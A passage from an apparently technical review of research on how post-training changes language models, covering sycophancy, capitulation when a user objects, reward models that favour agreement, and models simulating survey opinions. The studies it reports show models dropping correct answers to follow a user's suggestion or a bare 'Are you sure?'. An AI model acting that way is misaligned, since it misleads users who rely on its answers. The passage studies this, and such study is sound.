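where p₀ is the probability without the suggestion. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. A flip occurs when x becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as gap₀. The reverse does not always hold, because a third option may come out on top.

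Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.80 and B 0.10, so the gap in log probability is log 8, or about 2.1. After the user suggests B, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.35, and the gap is about 0.5. The suggestion narrowed the gap by about 1.6, but the model still answers C. The same shift would have changed the answer to B if the gap had started at 1.

To compare suggestions fairly, Yao and colleagues took the questions that each model answered correctly on its own and sorted them into five groups by the size of the gap. This let them compare models that were about equally confident in their answers.

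Post-training made the top answer's lead over the runner-up two to twenty times larger. On MMLU, the released models gave their top answer a median probability of at least 0.89 but were only 57 to 71 percent accurate, in line with the overconfidence found in the interpolation studies. The strength of the suggestion's push differed much less between loosely and firmly held answers than the lead did. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models in this test, even though the suggestion pushed them no less. Models that hold their answers more firmly are also harder to correct when they are wrong.

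### How base models rank sources

The researchers ranked the suggestions by their average push and compared each base model's ranking with that of its released descendants. They used ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is almost always wrong, or firm wording against hedged wording. Testing these across five base-to-release pairs and four datasets gave 200 cases. In 196 of them, the suggestion that pushed the base model harder also pushed the released model harder.

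This is strong evidence that base models already treat sources differently, though most of the ten comparisons were large contrasts. Post-training reordered suggestions in the middle of the ranking. The ranking also doesn't follow credibility alone, because a user who insisted on an answer influenced the models more than a professor who specialized in the topic.

Mentioning an answer can make a model more likely to choose it, even when no one endorses it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about which answer is correct, but it had between 50% and 100% of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion added about one logit to the effect of the mention alone, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. A suggestion from a stranger described as nearly always wrong had about the same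 effect as the mention alone.

Post-training widened these differences in three of the lineages. In the released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, a professor or the user added two to four logits, which multiplies the odds by roughly 7 to 55. In the Llama 3.1 lineage, including Tülu 3, both effects stayed near the base model's level. Post-training also made every lineage discount the unreliable stranger slightly. Some of this is arguably an improvement, since a model that can't answer a question should give weight to a professor and little to someone who is usually wrong.

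### How tuned models respond to objections

The results were different when the objection came after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, except on one dataset whose questions had only two options. On MMLU, these models dropped almost none of their firmest answers and at most 20 percent of the answers in each other firmness group, except for Qwen2.5's two loosest groups. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answers more often than its base model at each level of firmness. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest ones.

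The training stage responsible for capitulation differed between lineages. Tülu 3 capitulated most often after SFT, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage, but how much SFT added is unknown because the base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" appeared above the question, the post-trained models followed it on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they would have answered correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61 to 100 percent of them. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers after each training stage. Qwen2.5's instruct model gave up only about a quarter, so post-training does not inevitably produce this level of compliance.

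Base models were less steady in this version of the test. The Llama 3.1 base model flipped on about half of the questions, regardless of how strongly it had favoured its first answer. This may be because base models tend to repeat an answer already given in the text. After a bare objection, the model's own letter is the only one proposed as the answer, but naming an alternative adds a second. If so, keeping the answer after a bare objection would show little about resistance to pressure. Filling in the model's first answer for it, sometimes with a letter it did not favour, would test this explanation.

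Capitulation is clearly stronger after post-training in the lineages that Yao and colleagues tested, but base models in general may not be free of it. Yao's team cites a 2026 study by Rifo Genadi and others in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge.

### The chat template and the single token

An instruct model normally receives its input in a chat template, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. A base model has had little or no training on that format, so a difference between the two models could come from the template. Yao and colleagues ran every model with and without the template.

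In the base models, adding the template changed the median lead by less than half a logit, except in Llama 3.1, where the lead fell by up to 1.3. It changed the push of any suggestion by at most 1.3 logits. The order of suggestions changed little in three base models but more in Qwen2.5. The Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 instruct models were about as firm without the template as with it. The template raised Mistral's lead from 5–8 logits to 14–16, so much of its firmness depends on the format.

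These figures make it unlikely that the chat template explains the results for suggestions in the prompt. They are less informative about capitulation, because the conversation test used the chat template for every model.

Because the test reads a single token, it doesn't need a second model to grade free-form answers. To check this method, the researchers let each model continue writing, and the written letter matched the predicted one at least 98.5 percent of the time, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. But a model that reasons before answering might notice the user's mistake or reason its way to accepting it, and the test would detect neither. The test also stops after one objection, while real users may repeat theirs.

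Suggestions in the prompt had a similar effect on larger models, and the effect did not shrink with size in tests of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at up to 72 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model still changed its answers more easily than the 8-billion-parameter instruct model.

### Why studies of suggested answers disagree

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) independently made the same separation, calling the gap "truth margin" and the push "manipulation sensitivity". The study tested 56 models on factual questions with two options. In matched pairs, instruct models flipped on 16.3 percent of items and base models on 23.3 percent. The gap was larger in the instruct models, by a median of 10.75 logits, but the push did not change reliably when measured relative to the spread of each model's gaps.

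The benefit of post-training depended on model size. The instruct version was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. When post-training made a small model less robust, the drop was often large.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. The researchers added seven kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, including suggested answers, irrelevant facts and wrongly labelled examples. Their main comparison is the number of times each model switched from the correct answer to the one the cue favoured. Four of five base models had under 5 percent as many switches as their instruct versions. But far fewer questions qualified for the base models, because a model had to answer correctly without the cue and then, with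 the cue, either keep that answer or switch to the favoured one. The rates below correct for this, using the paper's counts.

| Model | Qualifying cases: base / instruct | Flip rate: base / instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,173 / 12,686 | 0.3% / 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,987 / 16,458 | 1.6% / 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,437 / 11,290 | 6.6% / 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3,707 / 11,046 | 7.6% / 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,248 / 15,583 | 54% / 24% |

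The difference remains large in four families and reverses in Qwen2.5. The low number of qualifying cases is a reason for caution. On MMLU questions with a suggested answer, 159 cases qualified for the Llama base model and 971 for its instruct version, although Yao and colleagues measured similar accuracy for the two (64 and 67 percent). Gupta's prompts probably failed to bring out much of the base model's knowledge. A model that gives nearly the same letter to every question will sometimes be right, and suggestions will not change its answer.

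The prompt format may be responsible. Yao's prompts ended with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural continuation even for a base model, while Gupta and colleagues asked for a letter in the user's message and read the next token. Yao and De Marez provide better evidence on suggested answers because both confirmed in other ways that their base models could answer the questions.

Gupta and colleagues' measurements inside the models fit this reading. They trained classifiers on the base models' activations to predict which cues would flip the instruct version's answers. A suggested answer left a clear trace in the base models, while the other cues left almost none. Base models therefore seem to register a suggestion even when their answers don't change. In OLMo 2, the flip rate across all the cues rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after SFT, the largest change between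 any two stages. The researchers did not run the "Are you sure?" test, so their results don't address capitulation in conversation.

De Marez's team raise a possible conflict with calibration. If firmness protects a model from wrong suggestions, training that makes it less confident could also make it easier to sway. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it shrinks the gap between answers and the push from a suggestion in the same proportion. Blending weights isn't guaranteed to do this, so a blend with a lower ECE than the instruct model might also flip more often, and a test of calibration alone would miss it.

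### What the preference pairs teach

The opposite effects of DPO in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 suggest that the data matter more than the method. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* by changing the data while keeping the starting model and training method fixed. They asked 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then followed up with 11 objections of varying force. Olmo 3 gave up 12 percent of its correct answers after SFT and 32 percent after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through the final stage.

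Half of the DPO pairs for Olmo 3 took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to capitulate. Training on these pairs alone produced a capitulation rate of 35 percent. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6 percent, well below where it started. Across 15 versions of the data, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' capitulation rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained model's rate.

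The preference pairs looked harmless. Only 4 percent were multi-turn conversations, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, none of which had a sycophantic answer. Removing the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect. Ordinary SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which suggests that much of the effect came from the contrast between the two source models.

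Like Yao and colleagues, Blank's team found that capitulation fell slightly from SFT to DPO in the official Tülu 3 checkpoints. But when the team regenerated the Tülu answers with the same two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate. Preference tuning can therefore increase or reduce capitulation, depending on which models wrote the answers. The study included no base models, so its results isolate the effect of DPO after SFT but not the effect of SFT itself.

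### When RLHF amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for the direction of the change. They start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which weights each answer by exp(r/β). (Their β is the inverse of the penalty strength used here.) Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the reference model's possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Adding up the new probabilities in each group gives

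odds of agreeing after tuning = odds before × m_agree / m_correct

where m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m_correct is the same average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy rises if m_agree is larger. The change is small when the reference model already gives one kind of answer nearly every time, so firm knowledge protects a model here too.

With a strong penalty, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model agrees 20 percent of the time and every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, and one in ten is charming enough to earn 3, so agreeing answers average only 0.3. With a penalty of β = 2, tuning lowers the rate of agreement to 17 percent, but it raises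 the rate to 21 percent at β = 1 and 58 percent at β = 0.5.

In the ideal case, a blend at λ behaves like a model trained with penalty β/λ. If training used β = 0.5, these three rates are the values at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Sycophancy would first fall and then rise steeply as λ increases, and a researcher who tested only λ = 0.25 would conclude that preference tuning reduces it.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward to human judgements by comparing answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the user. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. If the average of these values across pairs is positive, and the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the learned reward also favours agreement on average. The average can be negative even when people favour the agreeing answer in most pairs. This happens, for example,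 if they prefer it 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by writing prompts that contained a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts as the number of samples grew, and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

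A model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it came from. The share of prompts where the reward favoured agreement cannot explain this by itself, since most prompts favoured correction. The size of the reward differences and how often the reference model agreed or corrected before tuning also matter. The scored answers were written under instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what the reference model would write without those instructions.

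The theory explains why preference tuning can increase or decrease sycophancy, but its account of how the data produces the bias doesn't cover Blank's result. It attributes the bias to comparisons between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them, and the Olmo 3 pairs contained almost no such comparisons. The theory allows the reward for each prompt to take any value, whereas a real network generalizes from one kind of prompt to another.

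Shapira's team also propose a correction that subtracts β · log(m_agree / m_correct) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that amount is positive. They prove that this keeps agreement at the reference model's level with the smallest possible change to the tuned model. They have not tested the correction in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement.

### What a sweep over λ could hide

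Suppose a researcher blends a base model with its instruct version and records how often a suggested answer flips each blend. If the logits change linearly with λ, so do the gap and the push, because both are sums and differences of logits. The following invented numbers describe one question with two options:

gap = 1 + 5λ

push = 1.5 + 2.5λ

| λ | Gap | Push | Lead left after the suggestion | Result |
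|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | flip |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | tie |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 | no flip |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | no flip |

The user's suggestion affects the odds more as λ increases, even though the answer stops flipping above λ = 0.2. The suggestion multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 4.5 in the base model and by about 55 in the instruct model. The answer stops flipping only because the model's preference for the right answer grows faster than the suggestion's effect. A graph of the flip rate alone would therefore make it look as if a small amount of post-training cures sycophancy.

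Whether this counts as more sycophancy depends on the measure. The suggestion raises the probability of the wrong answer from 27 to 62 percent in the base model and from 0.2 to 12 percent in the instruct model. The instruct model's increase is smaller in percentage points but far larger as a multiple. The instruct model is safer for someone who reads only the top answer, but measuring how much weight a model gives to a user's opinion also requires comparing the push at equal gaps.

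The same sweep would also miss capitulation. Yao's results suggest that a blend could change its answer less often when the suggestion is in the prompt but more often when the user objects afterwards, so the researcher would need to run both tests at every λ. The blends suggested earlier, between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, would suit the capitulation test well because Blank's team found that DPO raised capitulation in one model and slightly lowered it in the other.

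## What base-model comparisons show about expressed opinions

Questions about politics, morals or taste have no answer key, so researchers judge a model's opinions by comparing them with the answers of a group of people. Interpolation has added little evidence so far, and the result below comes from a single sentence in a paper about calibration. Most of the evidence compares base models with released ones, but one set of experiments varies the strength of training directly.

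### Three ways to read an opinion

A researcher can use a survey question to measure a model's answers in three ways. If the question is about closing a high street to cars, with four options from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", the researcher can read the model's probabilities for the four option letters. This is quick, but a model may favour a letter because of its position in the list. The researcher can also leave the options out, sample a hundred answers in the model's own words and have a second model sort them into the four categories. The third way is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

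*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that these methods measure. Emulation has the model answer as an individual respondent, and the researcher adds up many of these answers. Estimation has the model predict the whole population's answers at once. Doing well on one task doesn't guarantee doing well on the other, just as a committed supporter of one party may know accurately how many people vote for its rival.

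Shibani Santurkar and colleagues established the method this research usually follows in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They compared the probabilities models gave to the answer options in opinion surveys with people's actual answers, and found that base models matched people's answers more closely than tuned models did.

The standard measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance (TVD). For each option, it takes the difference between the share of people and the share of the model's answers, ignores the sign, adds up the differences and halves the sum:

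TVD = ½ Σᵢ | Hᵢ − Mᵢ |

Here Hᵢ is the share of people who choose option i and Mᵢ is the model's share. TVD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common, and it ignores the order of the options. Wasserstein distance accounts for order by counting how many positions each share would have to move, so moving a share from "strongly support" to "support" adds less to the distance than moving it to "strongly oppose". In the invented example below, the average position runs from 1 to 4.

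| Distribution | Shares of the four options (%) | Average position | TVD from people | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal guess | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shifted model | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Narrowed model | 15 / 70 / 15 / 0 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The shifted model's answers vary as much as the people's but lean the other way. The narrowed model's answers have the right average, but hardly any are at the extremes. Both models have the same TVD, so a rise in TVD after tuning doesn't show whether the answers shifted or narrowed. Both sets of answers are also further from the people's than a guess that gives every option the same share.

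### SimBench and questions that divide people

The broadest comparison comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, which combines 20 datasets of human answers. Besides opinion surveys, it includes moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and factual quizzes, so its overall score covers more than opinions. The score measures how much closer a model comes to the human answers than an equal guess:

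S = 100 · ( 1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, equal guess) )

A perfect match scores 100, a guess that gives every answer equal probability scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The researchers divide by the average for each dataset, because dividing question by question would mean dividing by zero when responses are evenly split. Of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. The best base model scored 15.9.

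The researchers then asked whether tuning helps or hurts depending on how much people disagree. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. They fitted a regression to about 208,000 model-question pairs, with separate slopes for base and instruct models, and controlled for differences in dataset difficulty and model quality. From full agreement to an even split, TVD falls by about 0.25 for base models and rises by about 0.10 for instruct models.

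Part of the base models' slope follows from how TVD is calculated. On a four-option question, an equal guess has a TVD of 0.75 when everyone agrees and 0 when people split evenly, so any model that stays close to an equal guess will seem to do better on divisive questions. The base models' low scores put them close to an equal guess. The instruct models' slope is better evidence of a real fault, because their predictions get worse as people disagree more, as expected if those predictions are too narrow.

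In 13 matched pairs of base and instruct models, the instruct model scored up to 40 points higher on questions where people largely agreed. The advantage disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, or a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a two-option question. On more evenly divided questions, the base model did better.

These comparisons also change the measurement method along with the model. Hu, Baumann and colleagues measured base models by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, and instruct models by the percentages they stated. This was reasonable because every instruct model they checked did worse when measured by option probabilities, often far worse than giving every option equal probability. But as a result, SimBench mostly compares base models answering as respondents would with instruct models estimating how a group would answer.

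The scores for OLMo 2 avoid this problem after the first stage, because the researchers read every post-trained checkpoint from stated percentages.

| OLMo 2 size | Base (option probabilities) | After SFT | After DPO | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

DPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points but raised the other two models' scores by 30 and 8.5. Preference tuning can therefore improve a model's predictions of what people think, at least where those predictions are poor after SFT.

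Fine-tuning on records of people's choices in psychology experiments can also help. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers trained this way, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for Meta's instruct version. Hu, Baumann and colleagues found that Centaur kept the base model's strength on divisive questions, whereas the instruct version gained most where people agree. The 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 14.5, above both the base (4.1) and instruct (−0.2) versions.

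### The blend that beat both parents

Hu and colleagues, whose blends provided most of the calibration evidence, also tested them on SimBench, a benchmark from another study led by Tiancheng Hu. The base model scored 7.7, the instruct model 18.2 and the best blend 20.4. Hu and colleagues don't name the model or give the value of λ, but the model was probably Gemma-3-12B, whose base and instruct versions have nearly the same SimBench scores (7.7 and 18.6).

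Even if tuning removed the diversity of human opinion from the model and blending restored it, that does not fully explain the scores. If tuning had only removed diversity, the base model would have been the best simulator on the path, but it scored 10.5 points below the instruct model. Tuning must also have improved the simulation in some way, or the change in reading method did.

The SimBench study tried to separate the gain from the loss with a mediation analysis, which split the overall effect into the part that came through changes in the entropy of the model's predictions and the part that didn't. Narrower, lower-entropy predictions reduced the instruct models' scores by 1.7 points on average, while everything else about them added 6.5. The second figure includes any benefit from getting predictions from the base and instruct models in different ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect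 of training.

A blend could also predict public opinion better than either original model even if the base model had no information about it. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on a question. The base model predicts 50 to 50, a TVD of 0.20, and the instruct model predicts 85 to 15, a TVD of 0.15. The average of the two predictions is 67.5 to 32.5, a TVD of only 0.025. Averaging in the base model's even split helped only by reducing the instruct model's overconfidence. Blending weights doesn't average predictions exactly, but it could have a similar effect.

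As a simple check, a researcher could mix the instruct model's stated percentages, in various proportions, with a guess that gives every option equal probability, and then score the mixtures. If the best mixture also scored about 20.4, lower confidence would explain the blend's advantage, and there would be no reason to think the blend had recovered any lost opinions. The researcher should also measure every blend using both option probabilities and stated percentages, because otherwise the curve may jump wherever the method changes.

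The 2.2-point gain over the instruct model is larger than the sampling error of about half a point that SimBench reports for its leading models. But the researchers choose the best blend after seeing the test scores, which makes it look slightly better than it is.

### Emulating people and estimating their answers

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both tasks on the same three pairs of base and released models. They took 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey about economic inequality. Each model answered for Americans in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

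For emulation, the base models continued an interview. To simulate a Democrat, the researchers added an exchange before the question in which the participant said they were a Democrat. They instructed the released models to answer as a person with that attribute. Each model gave 100 free-form answers per question, and another model sorted them into the survey's categories. In a check of 200 answers, its choices matched a research team member's 74 percent of the time. For estimation, the models predicted the percentages directly. The table shows the average TVD. Guessing equal percentages for every category would score 0.271.

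| Model | Emulation: base / released | Estimation: base / released |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 / 0.458 | 0.236 / 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 / 0.372 | 0.278 / 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 / 0.427 | 0.223 / 0.185 |

Base models emulated people better than their aligned versions did in every pair and for every group, but they beat a guess that gives every answer equal probability in only 11 of 21 cases across all models and groups. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model did no better than that guess. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the base models beat it in 20 of 21 cases, because their misplaced answers tended to fall close to the right option.

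The released model estimated more accurately than its base model in two of the three pairs. In the third, Olmo 3 7B, post-training lowered the error for the general public from 0.235 to 0.175 but raised it for very conservative people from 0.268 to 0.370. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers could test only on estimation, had the lowest error, 0.142.

Asking a released model for percentages is usually the better method if the goal is only to estimate how opinion divides. At 32 billion parameters, the released model's estimate was much closer to the survey than the base model's emulation was (a distance of 0.185 versus 0.274). The base model is the better choice for simulated interviews or synthetic respondents, where the text itself has to vary as people do. The released models' answers overlapped in wording 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' answers did, even though the researchers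 sampled the released models at a high temperature of 1.5.

The researchers also calculated the TVD between each of the 15 pairs of simulated groups and compared these distances with those between the real groups in the survey. In base models, the simulated groups were on average about 70 percent as far apart as the real ones. In released models, they were about twice as far apart as the real ones. For example, if real Democrats and Republicans differed by 0.30 on a question, a typical base model would put them about 0.21 apart and a released model about 0.60.

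Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a released model plays a single assistant character, which then plays the survey respondent, and that the simulated groups become stereotypes in the process. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training makes the answers less varied. This narrowing alone could produce much of the exaggeration. For example, if 65 percent of one group and 35 percent of another support a policy, the groups differ by 30 percentage points. If the model gives each group's majority answer 95 percent of the time, the difference grows to 90 points, even though the model has the majority right in both groups.

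The order of the distances between groups helps a little in choosing between these explanations. In the smaller Olmo model, post-training lowered the correlation between the simulated and real order from 0.68 to 0.35. In the larger one, the correlation hardly changed (0.61 before and 0.59 after), so the groups stayed in roughly the right places relative to one another and mainly moved further apart. A more direct test would be to artificially narrow the base models' answers and see whether the distances between groups double.

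The two versions received different prompts, and these comparisons, like others between base and released models, can't show that preference tuning caused the loss. They are still good evidence about which model to use for which task.

### Training a model towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) changed the training itself. They distinguish a model's default from its steerability. The default is the view the model expresses when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular perspective, and steerability is how well it adopts a perspective when told to. A model could have a strong default and still be fully steerable.

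Their questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individualism against collectivism, and describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The researchers trained twelve copies of a model, one towards each side of each dimension, and tested them on questions they had held back. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to take either side. They also tested whether the model could recognise a view, by describing the view and asking which of the two answers expressed it.

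The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1 after fine-tuning on one side's answers, and then after a second round of training on recognition questions alone.

| Share of held-out questions (%) | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
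| Recognises both views | 76 | 11 | 94 |

The model's default opinions shifted first, within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, and its steerability fell later. The same happened for work and family, two areas of life that the researchers had left out of training.

This table covers supervised fine-tuning, but DPO had a similar effect on GPT-4.1 mini. The default shifted almost completely at every penalty the researchers tried, but steerability depended on the penalty's strength, staying above 80 percent at β = 2 and falling below 25 percent at β = 0.05. (These values are converted, because the paper's β is the inverse of the penalty used here.) A model's default opinion can therefore change greatly while the model remains able to express others, if the penalty is strong enough.

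For RLHF, the researchers also tested conflicting preferences. When they reversed the preferred side on a quarter of the training questions, the reward model still learned to favour the majority's side almost everywhere. At the weakest penalty, the tuned model chose that side by default on 93 percent of questions, about the same as with unanimous preferences. When the preferences were split 55–45, it chose the majority's side on 70 percent. A minority as large as a quarter of the preference data can therefore almost disappear from the model's default answers, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about weak penalties.

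The loss of steerability was much smaller in free answers. Llama's answers in favour of the untrained side fell from 6.3 to 5.1 on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the requested view. The model could still argue for the side whose option it almost never chose, though less strongly. Under RLHF, free-answer steerability also fell with longer training, but it didn't fall further with weaker penalties, and some models with strong penalties ended up the least steerable. Training had also damaged some of these models in other ways. For example, at one setting they gave only 13 percent of their probability to the two answer letters.

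Steering may fail because the model recognises the requested answer but does not give it, or because it can no longer tell which answer fits. On the cultural questions, most steering failures came with recognition failures, and training on recognition restored both recognition and steering. This supports the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts and the model may have carried over what it learned from one to the other.

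A second experiment weakens the case that recognition is a general cause. Dierking and colleagues repeated the training with Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition training afterwards still raised steerability to 66 percent.

GPT-4.1 mini had already been through post-training, and the other starting models may not have been base models either. The experiments isolate the effect of additional one-sided training. They would also suit interpolation unusually well, since the researchers know exactly what changed between the first and last Llama checkpoints. If the default shifts at a smaller λ than steerability does, as the DPO runs suggest it might, some blends would keep the trained default and most of the ability to take the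 other side.

### Where a political leaning comes from

The same Llama model sided with the liberal group on 82 percent of the political questions before the one-sided training began. So a political lean in a tuned model doesn't by itself show that the last stage of training caused it.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the source of models' political leanings in the training text. They sampled documents from the data behind Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the ratio was 6.3 to 1 for SFT and 4.5 to 1 for DPO, though a smaller share of the documents was political than in the pretraining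 data.

They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, and compared each model's positions on eight policy issues with those in its training data. For Olmo 3, the correlation was about 0.91 in the base model, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. The base model already leaned the same way as the released model on these issues, but less consistently.

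This is reasonable evidence that the direction of a political lean can exist before preference tuning, but weaker evidence that a model's own data caused its lean. Each correlation covers only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets were so alike (an average correlation of 0.96) that one model's positions would probably match another model's data nearly as well. The correlations also don't measure how strong a lean is, so they would stay the same if post-training doubled every position.

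Document counts are particularly hard to interpret for DPO, because a pair whose two answers lean left to the same degree doesn't push the model further left. Researchers would have to compare the two answers in each pair instead. Ceron and colleagues had all the training stages for only one model family, so they can't say how general the pattern is.

### Which changes could be intended

A shift in a model's average opinion may be deliberate, as when developers train a model not to repeat popular misconceptions. Hu, Baumann and colleagues found that on questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and manipulative attitudes, even the leading models often predicted people's answers worse than a guess that gave every option equal probability, which may partly reflect such training. But a shift can also come from an unintended imbalance in the data. The measurements look the same in both cases, so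 telling them apart requires evidence of what the developer intended.

A narrower spread of answers can be useful if it applies only to the default. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with meat when it knows nothing about the user. This consistent default is acceptable as long as the assistant changes its suggestion when it learns that the user is vegan. The same consistency is a fault in a simulated survey, where the researcher wants to study the variation between answers.

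Lost steerability is the hardest of the three to defend. Developers want models to refuse some roles, but a model can decline to express a view and still recognise it. A model that can no longer tell which answer a collectivist would give is less useful to collectivists and to anyone who wants to understand or argue with them.

Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers state the spread they want. Their objective adds a second charge to RLHF, for moving away from a chosen distribution of views q. When this charge has an effect, the best solution gives each view the share

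p(view) ∝ p_RLHF(view)^(1−α) · q(view)^α

where p_RLHF is the share under ordinary RLHF, and α rises from 0 towards 1 as the new charge grows relative to β. This is the same kind of mixture that blending produces in the ideal case, except that it mixes shares of views and leaves the choice of answers within each view unchanged. If ordinary RLHF would express one of two views 90 percent of the time and the target is an even split, α = 0.5 gives 75 percent. In two preliminary trials, the method moved a model's default towards the rewarded side on one cultural dimension while bringing its answers on another closer to the target. Someone still has to choose the target, and a survey, an even split and the base model's own distribution would each give a different one.

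## Where the method misleads and how to check it

A curve over λ can be accurate at every point and still lead to a wrong conclusion if the researcher picked the wrong models, tested them inconsistently, or read too much into λ. Most of these errors are easy to check for.

### Choosing the endpoints

When a researcher blends a base model with its released version to measure what the model loses through preference tuning, the result also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning, any distillation (training on another model's answers) and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

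In Huang and colleagues' figures for Tülu 3, DPO added fewer than half of the extra near-certain wrong answers, so attributing the whole rise to preference tuning would more than double its estimated effect. For the Think line of Olmo 3, the same mistake would overstate the loss of semantic diversity due to preference tuning about fifteenfold.

The remedy is to start from the SFT model. When developers publish a checkpoint for every stage, a researcher can give each stage its own coefficient:

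θ = θ_base + a·Δ_SFT + b·Δ_DPO + c·Δ_RL

Each Δ is the change that one stage made to the weights. A sweep from base to release moves a, b and c together. Holding a at 1 and c at 0 while b goes from 0 to 1 isolates the effect of DPO after that particular SFT. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 would add DPO's change to a model that never had SFT. DPO made that change to a model that had already been through SFT, so we would learn little about DPO from the result.

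It also helps to check which model was trained from which. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, measured how much the weights differ between several versions of Qwen3-4B. The instruct and "thinking" versions differed from each other by 0.027, but from the base model by 0.056 and 0.064. The two versions therefore probably share some post-training, and interpolating from the base model to either one would include the effects of that shared training.

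### Base models that have already seen instructions

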